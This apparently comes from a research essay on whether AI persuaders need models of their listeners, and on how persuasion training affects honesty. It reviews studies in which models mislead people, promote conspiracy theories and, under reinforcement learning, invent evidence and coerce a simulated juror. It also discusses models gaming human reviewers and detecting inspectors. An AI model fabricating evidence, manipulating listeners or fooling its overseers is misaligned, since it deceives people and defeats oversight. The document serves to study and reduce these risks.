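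Helpful targets can't be the whole explanation. If their hints had only helped o3 pick the right facts, those facts would have persuaded the bot too, so o3 must also have changed how much people cared about things. In a game about school lunches, one target preferred A because it gave students more choice. o3 replied that too much choice leads children to eat badly and throw food away, citing "studies" and a figure for wasted trays, neither of which was part of the game. The target began to waver and eventually chose B, the proposal o3 wanted, although o3 had never asked about the target's values.

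These experiments are small. After the team excluded unfinished games and games in which the target's first choice did not fit their values, 184 of 413 games remained in the role-play experiment and 146 of 422 in the experiment where targets used their own values. The 94% in the last row is 17 of 18 games. When the team put the mismatched games back in, o3 still beat the human persuaders in the revealed condition of both experiments. But when targets used their own values, its gain from being shown their state of mind was no longer statistically reliable.

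That gain matters for premise 2 because it measures how much knowing about the listener helps a persuader. It was 15 points in the role-play games, but with so few games the true value could be anything from about −7 to +36. Moore and colleagues have good evidence that o3 can persuade people without finding out much about them, but much weaker evidence on whether finding out more would make it more persuasive.

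### What the failure against the bot shows

Moore and colleagues conclude that humans and o3 have different styles of theory of mind. Humans can build a causal model of the other player, while o3 matches familiar situations to familiar arguments. They acknowledge other possible explanations for o3's failure in the hidden condition, including weak multi-step planning, the amount of information to track, and a target that breaks the normal rules of conversation. Language models learn mostly from people who are trying to understand each other, so a partner that answers only direct questions is unusual for them.

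The game requires two skills, finding out what is in the target's mind and calculating which facts will change its choice. o3's results in the revealed condition show that it was good at the calculation. The 2025 study offers some evidence about what was missing. In it, Moore and colleagues changed the hidden game for o1-preview. A hint that it might want to ask about preferences did not help. When they first showed it a perfectly played game, it won 12 of 20 games. When they replaced free conversation with a menu that made it choose between asking and disclosing, it won 16 of 20, about the same rate as when it could see the target's mind.

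The menu contained no information about what the target believed or wanted. o1-preview could apparently ask good questions and use the answers, but in free conversation it tended not to. Much of its failure was therefore due to propensity rather than a lack of capability. This was not true of models without special training in reasoning, which asked more questions when they had the menu but won no more games.

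The team argues that asking is part of theory of mind, because someone with a good model of other people realizes that they may want different things. That point is reasonable for comparing o1-preview with humans, but it carries less weight for the safety of an AI persuader. Capability is what matters for a weak pivotal act, and if a simple menu can bring out an ability, the system has that ability.

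A persuader "without planning theory of mind" can still have a model of the listener, because associative theory of mind predicts how people will respond. In a game about ocean energy, a target said they cared most about the health of the oceans. o3 immediately replied "Then B is your ally" and described the reefs that B's turbines would support. It may have done so only because arguments about reefs tend to go with concern about oceans, but it was still responding to what this person cared about.

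There is some evidence that language models pick up such information in ordinary conversation. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) describes linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes could estimate a listener's personality over a conversation and find where persuasion succeeded. The information is therefore present in the model, though the model may not use it to choose what to say.

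So the MindGames results count against the word "deep" in premise 2, at least for persuasion at o3's level. They do not show that a persuader needs no model of the listener at all.

### Newer models

By late 2026, o3 is an old model. The closest evidence on its successors comes from other tasks, and it is mixed.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models and 40 people could give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects around. For example, a player could make a hotel guest falsely believe that a clock is in the cupboard by letting the guest watch it go in, sending the guest out of the room and then taking the clock out. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the humans. Both the models and the humans were better at producing true beliefs than false ones, because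 a false belief requires hiding something.

This task requires planning to change what someone believes, which takes more than a rule about where people look for things. But the characters had no wishes of their own and went wherever the player sent them. The player also controlled everything they saw, so the player had nothing to learn by asking. The task therefore resembles the revealed condition of MindGames, in which o3 already did well. Slater and colleagues add that the models may have used shortcuts, since their success varied more between settings than the humans' did.

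Newer models do much worse when they have to work out what their partners need to know. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of AI agents on chores in a simulated house. Each agent knows different things, may be unable to enter some rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might put a bowl on a table in a room that another can't see into, and then have to tell that agent it's there. None of the seven models tested, including GPT-5.4, completed any of the hard tasks on all three attempts. But when asked directly what their partners knew, the models were right 45% of the time on average. Most of the failures the researchers examined were in coordination, such as withholding a fact that a partner needed or ignoring what a partner couldn't do.

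The score of zero is partly due to the test's design. Juneja and colleagues generated the hard tasks largely from examples that current models had already failed, and counted a task as complete only if a model succeeded three times in a row. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 3.3% of single attempts at the hard tasks and 17.5% at the standard ones. Still, the agents could do these tasks when everyone had all the information, so the difficulty came from dealing with what others did and didn't know.

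A model's answers to questions about beliefs are a poor guide to what it can do with those beliefs, sometimes overstating its ability and sometimes understating it. Juneja and colleagues found models that could report what a partner knew but did not act on it. In Slater and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 failed the question version of 102 false-belief tasks but still produced the belief in 74 of them.

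### Persuaders trained to track beliefs

*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) tested whether giving a persuader a better model of the listener makes it more persuasive, using a small language model with 3 billion parameters. Before each message, the persuader listed likely objections to its claim. A separate classifier then estimated from the conversation how strongly the listener held each objection. The researchers trained the persuader by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for arguments that increased the listener's agreement.

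With this information, the persuader moved listeners by an average of 17.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 14.6 for the same model after reinforcement learning alone and 12.5 for the much larger GPT-4o. The list of objections did not help by itself. Against the listener used in training, a version with the list but not the estimates achieved 11.9 points, compared with 19.2 for the full system and 14.7 for plain reinforcement learning. Replacing the estimates with the listener's actual attitudes raised the result only to 19.4, so a classifier that needs little compute provided nearly all of the benefit.

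The persuader also had to learn to use the information it was given about the listener. Giving the same information to the untrained model made no difference, and GPT-4o gained only about 1.5 points from it. This may partly explain why personal data added so little in the large UK experiment. The details there were also mostly of another kind, such as age and party, which are weak clues to which objection is holding someone back.

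The advantage grew with the length of the conversation. The persuader trained by reinforcement learning alone stopped improving after about three turns, while the one that tracked beliefs kept improving and was 10.6 points ahead by the tenth. However, against one listener model not used in training, the persuader did slightly worse with the belief information than without it.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used the listener's beliefs to reward a 4-billion-parameter persuader that never saw any estimate of the listener's attitudes. After each turn of a training conversation, the researchers privately asked the listener, another language model, three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader had understood the listener's worries, whether the persuader was being persuasive, and whether the listener now felt more open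 to the proposal. Each answer's score was the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The persuader's reward was half the change in the average score, so moving the listener from −0.4 to 0.2 earned it 0.3. At the end, it received a further reward that depended mainly on the listener's decision.

This persuader won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios. The best version trained without the belief reward reached 35.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model given only a prompt, reached 25.8%. Rewarding only changes in belief lowered acceptance to 19.2%, because the persuader made listeners more receptive but had little incentive to press them for a decision.

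The trained persuader opened about 80% of its conversations by asking about the listener's concerns, and later moved on to concrete plans and requests for agreement. It learned this from reward alone, without being told to, although it is far smaller than o3 and o1-preview, which lacked the habit of asking first. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed a similar sequence without this training. Failing to ask first therefore looks like a quirk of particular models that developers can fix.

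These results are some of the best support for premise 2, but they are seriously limited because all the listeners were language models. Liu and colleagues also designed theirs so that understanding them would help a persuader. Each had a hidden reason for resisting, such as a threat to its identity or a dislike of pressure, and each reason called for a different approach. A listener that heard the same tactic too often without progress became permanently resistant to it. Real people may behave this way, but the experiment did not test whether they do. Han and colleagues checked whether human readers could tell from the transcripts how far a listener had been persuaded, and the readers usually agreed with the listener's own rating. This is some evidence that the ratings are meaningful, but it does not show that the same arguments would have persuaded the readers.

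The systems were also small, which weakens the inference that a system able to model its listener must be dangerously capable. In *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model infer a listener's desires and beliefs step by step, using examples from earlier conversations. It predicted beliefs 22.8% better than GPT-5. They measured prediction, not persuasion, but their result suggests that a fairly modest system can build a useful model of a listener.

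### Persuasion stronger than today's

None of these experiments produced persuasion strong enough to change a hostile government's policy. They can only suggest whether a model of the listener becomes more or less necessary as the task gets harder.

Persuaders probably need a model of the listener's mind more when the stakes are high and the listener is careful. The people whom o3 persuaded were strangers choosing between made-up proposals, with little at stake. An official negotiating a treaty is more like the rational bot, who has fixed instructions, volunteers little and doesn't switch sides out of politeness. An older psychological theory, the Elaboration Likelihood Model, distinguishes between listeners who weigh an argument carefully and those who go by surface cues, such as its length or how confident it sounds. Moore and colleagues expect humans to do better than models like o3 with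 careful listeners, because humans can design an argument for the particular person, but they have not tested this. If they are right, o3's success with ordinary participants is weak evidence of how it would do with a foreign ministry.

Trial and error could make up for a poor model of the listener in a mass campaign, but a clumsy first attempt to persuade a head of government may end the conversation.

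The revealed condition, in which the persuader is told the target's state of mind, suggests another way around the problem. Diplomats and analysts already spend their careers learning what foreign leaders know, want and fear, and they could write this down for an AI. The AI might then be useful even if it were quite poor at finding these things out itself. It would still have to choose which facts to mention and which to leave out, and in the revealed condition o3 won about three times as often as the human persuaders.

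## Whether the same ability serves deception and manipulation

A system that can work out which true facts to mention and which to leave out can also use that skill to mislead. Premise 3 is the more general claim that the model of the listener that makes an AI persuasive also equips it to deceive and manipulate.

### The shared-function argument

One way to argue for the premise is to treat the model of the listener as a function, *f*, from messages to beliefs. For any message *m*, *f*(*m*) is how strongly the listener will favor the persuader's position after reading it. Suppose an AI persuader wants a legislator to support an inspection law and makes these predictions:

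| Message | Predicted support |
|---|---|
| A balanced summary of the accident reports | 55% |
| The same summary, without the fact that the worst accidents came before a recent reform | 65% |
| An invented accident in the legislator's own district | 80% |

An honest persuader considers only messages that are true and fair, so it sends the balanced summary. One that must tell the truth but need not be fair sends the selective summary, and one with no restrictions invents the accident. All three use the same *f* but search different sets of messages.

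Call the set of true and fair messages *H* and the set of all messages *M*. Every message in *H* is also in *M*, so

max *f*(*m*) over *M* ≥ max *f*(*m*) over *H*.

As long as *f* is accurate, lifting the restriction can't make the persuader weaker, and the persuader doesn't have to learn anything new about people. Someone might lift the restriction by deleting one sentence from the system's instructions.

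The restriction also depends on the model of the listener, because a message is fair only if it doesn't give the listener other false beliefs. The winning persuader in MindGames created such a belief using only true statements. A persuader has to foresee a false belief to avoid causing it, so an honest system with a poor model of its listeners would mislead them by accident more often. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) gives everyday examples of good uses. An assistant that infers what someone already knows can explain things at the right level, and one that infers what they want can tell whether "Help me file my tax return" is a request for an adviser or a lesson. Street warns that the same sensitivity to what users believe would let the assistant deceive them.

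The argument assumes that *f* is also accurate for dishonest messages. A persuader that had seen only honest conversations might be bad at predicting how people respond to threats or forged documents. But research on children suggests that understanding minds carries over fairly easily to deceiving them. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), researchers taught some three-year-olds about mental states and others about physical concepts. None of the children in the mental-state group could lie beforehand. After the training, they began to deceive consistently in a hiding game, although nobody had taught them to lie, and the effect lasted more than a month. The children who learned about physical concepts were much less inclined to lie.

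The children had a reason to lie, since fooling the experimenter won them a sticker. The same understanding can lead to different behavior when the incentives differ. Gao, Chen and Huang (2024) note that children with better theory of mind also tend to be more popular and more helpful. *Theory of Mind and Concealing vs. Forthcoming Communication in Adolescence* cites research in which young adolescents with good theory of mind told only occasional lies, mostly kind ones. But Premise 3 is about capability, and a child can have the ability to lie but seldom use it.

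There is also some evidence that persuasion and deception draw on different parts of theory of mind. *Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old* (Barajas, Linero and Alarcón, 2022) tested 143 children and found that understanding other people's emotions predicted how well they could persuade, while understanding beliefs did not. Studies of lying have mostly found a link with understanding false beliefs. A persuader might therefore be good with emotions without being especially good at planting false beliefs. Such a persuader could still be dangerous, because a manipulator needs skill with emotions to exploit someone's fear or loneliness.

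### Arguing for true and false conclusions

The best direct test of whether one system can argue people both into and out of believing conspiracy theories is in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a language model. They told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. About nine in ten of the theories were false when the researchers checked them.

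A version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the team had removed raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. Neither version was significantly better at raising belief than at lowering it. In the first experiment, however, 16% of people who heard the case against the theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

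The team then told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.0 points when arguing against it, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for it. The restriction reduced its effect by about 2 points in the first case, which could be due to chance, and by about 7 in the second. A persuader whose conclusion is true therefore loses little by being honest, so someone campaigning about AI risk could accept the restriction, provided the warning is accurate.

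Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations supporting the theory in which the model didn't really try to argue its assigned position. In these, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate facts. Even when it did try, its effect was only 64% as large as that of the unrestricted GPT-4o.

The remaining 4.6 points show that an argument can be unfair even when its claims are true. The restriction cut the share of plainly false claims made in support of conspiracy theories from 22.8% to 5.9%, but the model could still pick out suspicious facts and leave out the context that explained them, which psychologists call paltering. Belief still rose by 5.1 points in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims. A fact-checker checking one sentence at a time would miss this, so a developer would also have to check the overall impression.

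*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compares AI models with people paid to persuade others toward right or wrong answers. Claude and DeepSeek v3 were both better than the paid persuaders at leading people to wrong answers, but DeepSeek v3 was no better at leading them to right ones. So a model can be better than humans at dishonest persuasion without being better at honest persuasion.

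These experiments show that the same system can inform and mislead, but not that it uses a deep model of the listener for either. GPT-4o may simply have produced many plausible claims that listeners couldn't check, and o3 persuaded people in MindGames without learning much about them. If misleading people doesn't require a deep model of the listener, AI systems become dangerous well before they have one, although having one might make their deception more effective, particularly against careful people.

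### What sustained deception also requires

Misleading a stranger for ten minutes is much easier than deceiving a government for a year. A longer deception requires keeping a false story consistent, hiding one's aims, and often knowing when someone is watching.

According to *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?*, most psychological models of lying involve the extra work of holding back the truth, switching between true and false material, and keeping track of both. Children learn to lie before they learn to keep their lies consistent. For example, a child who denies having peeked at a hidden toy may then reveal the lie by naming the toy. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* reviews research linking telling the lie to understanding that people can hold false beliefs, and avoiding such slips to the harder skill of understanding what one person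 thinks another believes.

Language models have some of the same difficulties. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), models argued for right or wrong answers to reasoning questions for up to five minutes, and they had trouble defending some of the wrong answers coherently. The problem gets worse over longer periods, because every earlier statement limits what the liar can say next. *LH-Deception* (2025) builds a test around this constraint by having a model work through a long series of connected tasks.

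*Rift* (2026) describes a bluffing game in which models had to invent their own lies. By one measure, the models' internal activity was more complex for every lie than for the matching truth, and it became more complex still when they were also told to act naturally and avoid suspicion. This fits the idea that hiding a lie takes more work, but the instructions to hide it were also longer, which could explain the second increase.

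An honest persuader needs very little of what deception requires. It has to remember what it has said, but true statements don't contradict one another, so it doesn't have to keep track of two versions of events. An AI that openly campaigns for AI regulation has no aims to hide. It also doesn't need to tell whether its developers are testing it, since it should behave the same way in either case.

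Persuading officials might require more. Even an entirely honest negotiator practices concealment, because it has to keep secrets, such as the worst terms its side would accept, and remember what each party knows. A persuader that spends months with the same officials would also learn to notice when they become suspicious, and it could use that skill on its inspectors. So premise 3 is weaker for a short public campaign than for the long diplomatic effort that a treaty might need.

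It is also unclear how much inconsistency hurts deceivers. Jones and colleagues gave each participant five conversations with the same adviser. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an adviser that had always been right 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. A deceiver can therefore keep persuading people for much longer on questions whose answers don't become known quickly. Whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe is such a question, so it is hard to tell an honest AI persuader from a dishonest one by its record.

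### AI without models of humans

If knowledge of people is what lets a system manipulate them, developers could try to build AI without it. Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that safety researchers should put more effort into this.

Their main argument is about checking an AI's work. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and people review the plan before anyone builds it. An AI that knows nothing about the reviewers can get a plan approved only by making it good, or by luck, while one that models them can also do it by making the plan look good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the second AI to a student who studies old exams instead of the subject, so the exam no longer measures what the student knows.

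Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Say that half of the AI's plans are good, and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The chance that an approved plan is good is then

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 82%.

If the AI has learned what reviewers overlook, so that they approve 80% of its bad plans, the chance falls to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40) = 53%.

The reviewers are just as careful as before, but their approval now means very little.

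Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a small bug could turn human modelling into manipulation, because modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". A sign error would make a puzzle-solving system bad at puzzles, but it could make a system that serves human preferences work against those preferences. The conspiracy experiment gives a mild example for persuaders, since the same model raised or lowered belief by similar amounts depending on which side it was told to argue.

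They admit that avoiding models of humans would be difficult. People need to tell an AI what they want, and they can't easily specify a complicated task without relying on the AI to understand what they mean. Even abstract puzzles reveal something about the people who designed them. A request can also be seen as ruling out unwanted behavior. Each yes-or-no fact about what people want can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so narrowing a million possibilities to one takes at least about twenty such facts. A system that knows enough of these facts to be very useful therefore knows a lot about people.

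### Garrabrant and Shah on oversight

Garrabrant discussed the idea with Rohin Shah of DeepMind in February 2021, in a conversation published as Bensinger (2021), *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. By then Garrabrant had refined what "close" meant, and worried more that overseers would be unable to tell whether a system was modeling people or manipulating them than that it would suddenly switch from one to the other. Garrabrant thought that after twenty years of work, researchers might be able to tell whether a superintelligent system was thinking about physics or about humans, but saw no hope of telling whether a system thinking about humans was helping its overseers or manipulating them.

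Shah was more optimistic about oversight and thought that keeping AI ignorant of people would make oversight harder. Overseers can judge an AI's results alone, or they can also judge the steps it took to reach them. Judging the steps might catch bad reasoning early, but it also teaches the AI what its overseers approve of. Developers who want an AI that knows nothing about people may therefore have to give up one of their better ways of keeping it honest. Shah conceded during the conversation that such feedback gives the AI more information about people than he had realized, but he still thought it was the far more promising approach.

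He also doubted that AI without models of humans could do enough. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, shows that an AI can be superhuman at one scientific task without a model of human minds. But Shah thought that general reasoning would be much easier to learn from people than from scratch. Garrabrant agreed that the plan was unlikely to work, but was pessimistic enough about the alternatives to want more research on it.

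A sufficiently general system might also rebuild whatever its developers left out. To be useful on new problems, it has to be able to learn skills that nobody gave it, such as repairing a machine that hasn't been invented yet. Predicting how people react is another such skill, and it helps with almost any goal that involves them. Disabling the part of the system that predicts people would then only delay the system in learning to do so again. Shah similarly argued that an AI scientist slightly smarter than humans might be safe because it knew nothing about them, but that a far more capable one that wanted more resources would have reason to learn about humans.

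Developers could instead train the system to avoid thoughts of manipulation, using a detector that interrupts such thoughts. This might work most of the time, but it would change the system's propensity to manipulate people, not its capability.

An AI persuader is an especially poor candidate for this approach. A physics system can be useful while thinking only about the physical world, which is safer than thinking about people. A persuader has to think about people, so its developers would have to separate honest thoughts about them from manipulative ones, which Garrabrant thought nobody could do. Its work would also be harder to review, because reviewers would have to judge whether a message is honest by reading text written to convince people.

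Shah's argument for oversight gives little reassurance about a persuader. He estimated, with figures he made up for illustration, that judging an AI's reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about humans, but a sales or marketing system only about 1% more. The increase is small because a persuader would already need to know so much about people. Despite their disagreement, both researchers thought it wise to steer AI away from such jobs, and Shah said it was plausible that developers should not build systems for them at all.

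### The marginal-risk reply

A defender of the proposal can accept premise 3 and reply that general models already have the ability, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing, including novels, arguments and advertisements. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves thought an AI would be much more likely to develop models of humans from such material than from an artificial virtual world. If every general model already has the ability, one more system that uses it to warn people about AI adds little new danger.

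There is good evidence that general models learn about other minds. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) traces the internal steps by which models work out what characters in simple stories believe, including when the characters are wrong. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports research in which GPT-4 could carry out simple deceptions that an older GPT-3 model could not, though it is unclear whether size, data or training methods made the difference. The most practical evidence comes from the conspiracy experiment, in which GPT-4o needed no special training to follow an instruction to mislead people, and did so in 97% of conversations. Removing its safeguards made no clear difference to how much it persuaded them.

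The reply is weaker for abilities that general models don't yet have. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, found that successive open models had improved at reading comprehension but not comparably at theory of mind. Training for persuasion might fill that gap. The small persuaders described earlier became more effective when researchers trained them to use a listener's beliefs, so a model built to persuade would probably have abilities that an ordinary chatbot lacks or seldom uses.

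How much danger the persuader adds therefore depends on how strong it has to be. A persuader no better than existing models adds little danger, but a campaign could use those models instead. If premise 1 is right and governments will only respond to something much stronger, the developers must build an ability that nobody else has yet, and their work might leak or show others how to do the same. The reply is most convincing for persuaders that would be too weak to influence governments if premise 1 is right.

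The reply also doesn't show that the persuader would be weak enough for a weak pivotal act, because the models already in use may not be harmless either. Building the persuader could still be justified if it added little to the existing risk.

### Narrower persuaders

Developers could also limit what the persuader does, most simply by having it only draft text for human advocates, who check it and decide what to send. This mainly weakens premise 4, the step from ability to danger, because the AI has no direct contact with the public. People also remain responsible for keeping messages true and fair.

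Limiting the AI to drafting text for human advocates would make it less persuasive. Jones and colleagues found conversations much more persuasive than fixed hints, but their hints were bare statements such as "The correct answer is: A", so a well-written essay would lose less. In the large UK experiment, a 200-word message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. Human advocates could hold the conversations using the AI's drafts, but they would lack the speed that gave AI much of its lead over the elite debaters. Because the advocates already believe in the cause, they may also be slow to notice when a draft exaggerates it.

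A second design would find facts, check them and rank them by relevance, without predicting how anyone will respond. People would then choose what to say. This weakens premise 2, that strong persuasion needs a deep model of the listener, and the success of prompts that tell models to use facts suggests that this design might work reasonably well on the public. But if developers build it from a general language model, the model would still contain a lot of information about people, and a different prompt could make it use that information.

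Developers could instead restrict the messages. For example, experts could write and check 500 true statements about AI risk, and a small model would only choose which ones to show each person. This weakens premise 3, because the model could predict people's reactions very well and still be unable to invent an accident or threaten anyone. It could still mislead people by showing them a biased selection of true statements. There are about 255 billion ways to choose five statements out of 500, so nobody could check every combination for fairness. Requiring each selection to include the best counterargument would help, though it would probably make the campaign less persuasive.

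A reader of the conversation between Garrabrant and Shah suggested limiting an AI's theory of mind, for example to that of a five-year-old or to people from one culture. For a persuader, the cultural limit seems more practical. It would reduce the harm that a misaligned system could do in other cultures, but a treaty needs governments from several cultures to agree, so one such system couldn't persuade them all.

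Some tools would reduce the need for persuasion. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends favoring advances that help honest communication more than deception, such as trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify observations. If governments could verify how much computing power their rivals used to train AI, a minister who feared a rival would cheat could look at the measurements instead of trusting a persuader's assurances. This weakens premise 1, that the task needs more persuasion than people can manage, but only for governments that want an agreement and don't trust the others to keep it.

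## What training a model to persuade does to its honesty

An AI persuader that can deceive people might never do so, depending on its propensity to deceive, which developers shape through training. The obvious way to train a persuader is to reward it when someone's opinion moves in the desired direction, but that reward is the same whether the persuader explained something or made something up. In the large UK experiment, accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose, though comparing finished models doesn't show how a single model changes during training.

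In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied small models as they were trained to persuade. The models became far more persuasive and learned to invent evidence.

### Training a prosecutor

Wei and colleagues built a game from records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. A small language model plays the prosecutor and receives a list of the evidence. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays a juror who can't see the list. The prosecutor addresses the juror three times, and after each speech the juror states the probability that the defendant is guilty.

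The main prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. The team trained them by reinforcement learning on 1,121 cases and kept another 100 for testing. The reward was

*r* = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1*r*_f,

where μ₀ is the juror's belief in guilt at the start, μ₃ is its belief after the third speech, and *r*_f is a score for writing in the required format. A prosecutor that moves the juror from 0.10 to 0.60 therefore earns 0.50 plus a small formatting bonus. The instructions told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented, but nothing in the reward depended on honesty.

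The fixed list of evidence makes lies easy to identify, because the prosecutor must have invented any witness or document that isn't on it. An AI auditor checked each transcript for 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which the team classed as misaligned. Some of the 11 distort the facts, for example by inventing evidence or misdescribing a real item. Others are coercive, such as threatening the juror or dictating what it should believe.

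The 31 permitted strategies include time pressure, appeals to fear, and priming, which the team defines as influencing people through small cues, often without their noticing. Some of these would count as manipulation by the definition used here, so the audit probably understates the amount of manipulation.

### Invented evidence

The prosecutors faced either a neutral juror, who started at a 50% probability of guilt, or a stubborn one, who started at 10% and was instructed to demand overwhelming evidence. Before training, Qwen3-4B shifted the stubborn juror's belief by an average of 0.49 and Qwen3-8B by 0.37. Training raised the shift to 0.86 for both models. After training, the stubborn juror therefore ended at 96% on average, and its verdict was a very poor guide to how strong the evidence was.

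The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%, and fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Lying was more common with the stubborn juror than with the neutral one. At the end of training, Qwen3-4B invented evidence in 73% of games against the neutral juror and in nearly all games against the stubborn one. This suggests that a persuader meant to convince governments that don't want to be persuaded may be especially prone to lying.

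In one case, two men were charged with stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first speech, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45% and pointed out that there was no eyewitness or confession. The trained prosecutor then produced a note in one defendant's handwriting: "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." The prosecutor also described surveillance video from a pub, although the court records end in 1913, before such cameras existed.

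The video is absurd, but the note is well chosen because the prosecutor supplied what the juror had said was missing. As the shared-function argument predicts, a persuader that knows what a listener doubts can use that knowledge to find a good explanation or a good lie, and here the training had rewarded the lie.

Without further training, the models also invented more claims in conversations outside the courtroom, when they played a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house or a nutritionist advising a patient. Qwen3-8B invented more than twice as many.

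A model that invents evidence after its developers told it to be honest is misaligned, so this experiment suggests that ordinary persuasion training could easily produce a misaligned persuader.

### Deception or hallucination

The model may have invented the note because it lost track of what was on its list, even though the note looks like a lie. Wei and colleagues classify a fabrication as deception if the model recognizes that the claim is unsupported, and as hallucination if it doesn't.

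To separate the two, they collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three points in training and asked models from all three points whether the claims were true. Sometimes they showed the model only the case, the evidence and the claim. Other times they replayed the trial up to just before the fabrication, then had the judge interrupt with the question and require a truthful answer.

The fabrications became more blatant during training, in that any given model found the later ones easier to spot. But the models also got worse at spotting fabrications, accepting more of the same claims as true. They made more mistakes during a trial than when the researchers asked them directly.

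Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrications are hallucinations. The model's answers to direct questions are better evidence for this than its statements during a trial, because a model that tells a judge its claim is true might believe it or might just be staying consistent with what it said earlier.

The juror is misled in both cases, but a detector that looks for signs that a model knows it is lying would miss a fabrication that the model believes is real.

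### Honest arguments also worked

To find out which strategies went with large shifts in belief, the team also analyzed 8,800 games, removing the average differences between cases, models and prompts before measuring how each strategy was related to the juror's final belief. Without this adjustment the comparison would be misleading, because some cases are easy to win however the prosecutor argues.

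Misrepresentation, telling the juror what to believe and inventing evidence were among the strategies most strongly associated with success. Success was also associated with logical appeals and with anchoring, in which the speaker uses an early piece of information as a reference point. These correlations don't prove that any strategy changed the juror's mind, but they suggest that the prosecutor had honest ways to earn a high reward. The reward didn't favor these over dishonest ones, so training could settle on whatever worked and was easy to find.

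### Remedies

The simplest remedy was guidance, in which the team gave the prosecutor definitions of all 42 strategies and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, this reduced misaligned strategies per game by 6.2% for Qwen3-4B and 13.8% for Qwen3-8B.

They then added a step before reinforcement learning in which the prosecutor learned to imitate clean demonstrations, 614 transcripts without any misaligned strategies. The reductions became 45.1% and 16.4% with demonstrations by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, and 19.2% and 27.2% with demonstrations that the small models had produced themselves.

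Most of this wore off once the models were trained only to shift beliefs. In one transcript, a model with the guidance wrote in its private reasoning that it would make no false claims, then presented an invented letter. It dated the letter November 1, 1849, and said this was a week before an assault that took place two days later, on November 3.

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that the auditor found:

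*r* = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1*r*_f − 0.3*n*,

where *n* is the number of different misaligned strategies in the game. A small example with invented numbers shows how this changes which approach wins. Suppose the juror starts at 0.10, and ignore the formatting bonus.

| Approach | Final belief | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue from the real evidence | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
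| Also invent a witness | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Also invent a witness and dictate the verdict | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The penalty changes the winner from the most dishonest approach to the honest one, but only by a small margin. The invented witness adds 0.25 to the juror's belief, so the penalty has to be larger than that. If the auditor missed one invented witness in five, the average penalty would be 0.24, and inventing a witness would again score higher than honesty, at 0.51.

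The penalty also deters lying less when the real evidence is weak. If that evidence could move the juror only to 0.40, an honest prosecutor would score 0.30, while one that invented a witness would still score 0.45. Because the formula counts each strategy once per game, a prosecutor that has invented one witness can invent five more without further penalty. A developer could fix that by penalizing every false claim.

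The actual results after 200 steps of training with the penalty were:

| Preparation before training | Model | Fall in misaligned strategies | Rise in belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Qwen3-4B | 56.7% | 27.3% |
| Guidance | Qwen3-8B | 55.3% | 26.0% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | Qwen3-4B | 72.1% | 31.0% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | Qwen3-8B | 60.5% | 48.5% |

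Combining all three remedies worked best and gave the small models a balance of persuasion and honesty similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and the larger GPT-5.5. When a Qwen3-4B trained this way prosecuted the theft of the sailor's clothes, it relied on real evidence, such as the clothes under the bed and the defendants' false denials. The juror reached 82% and voted to convict after two speeches.

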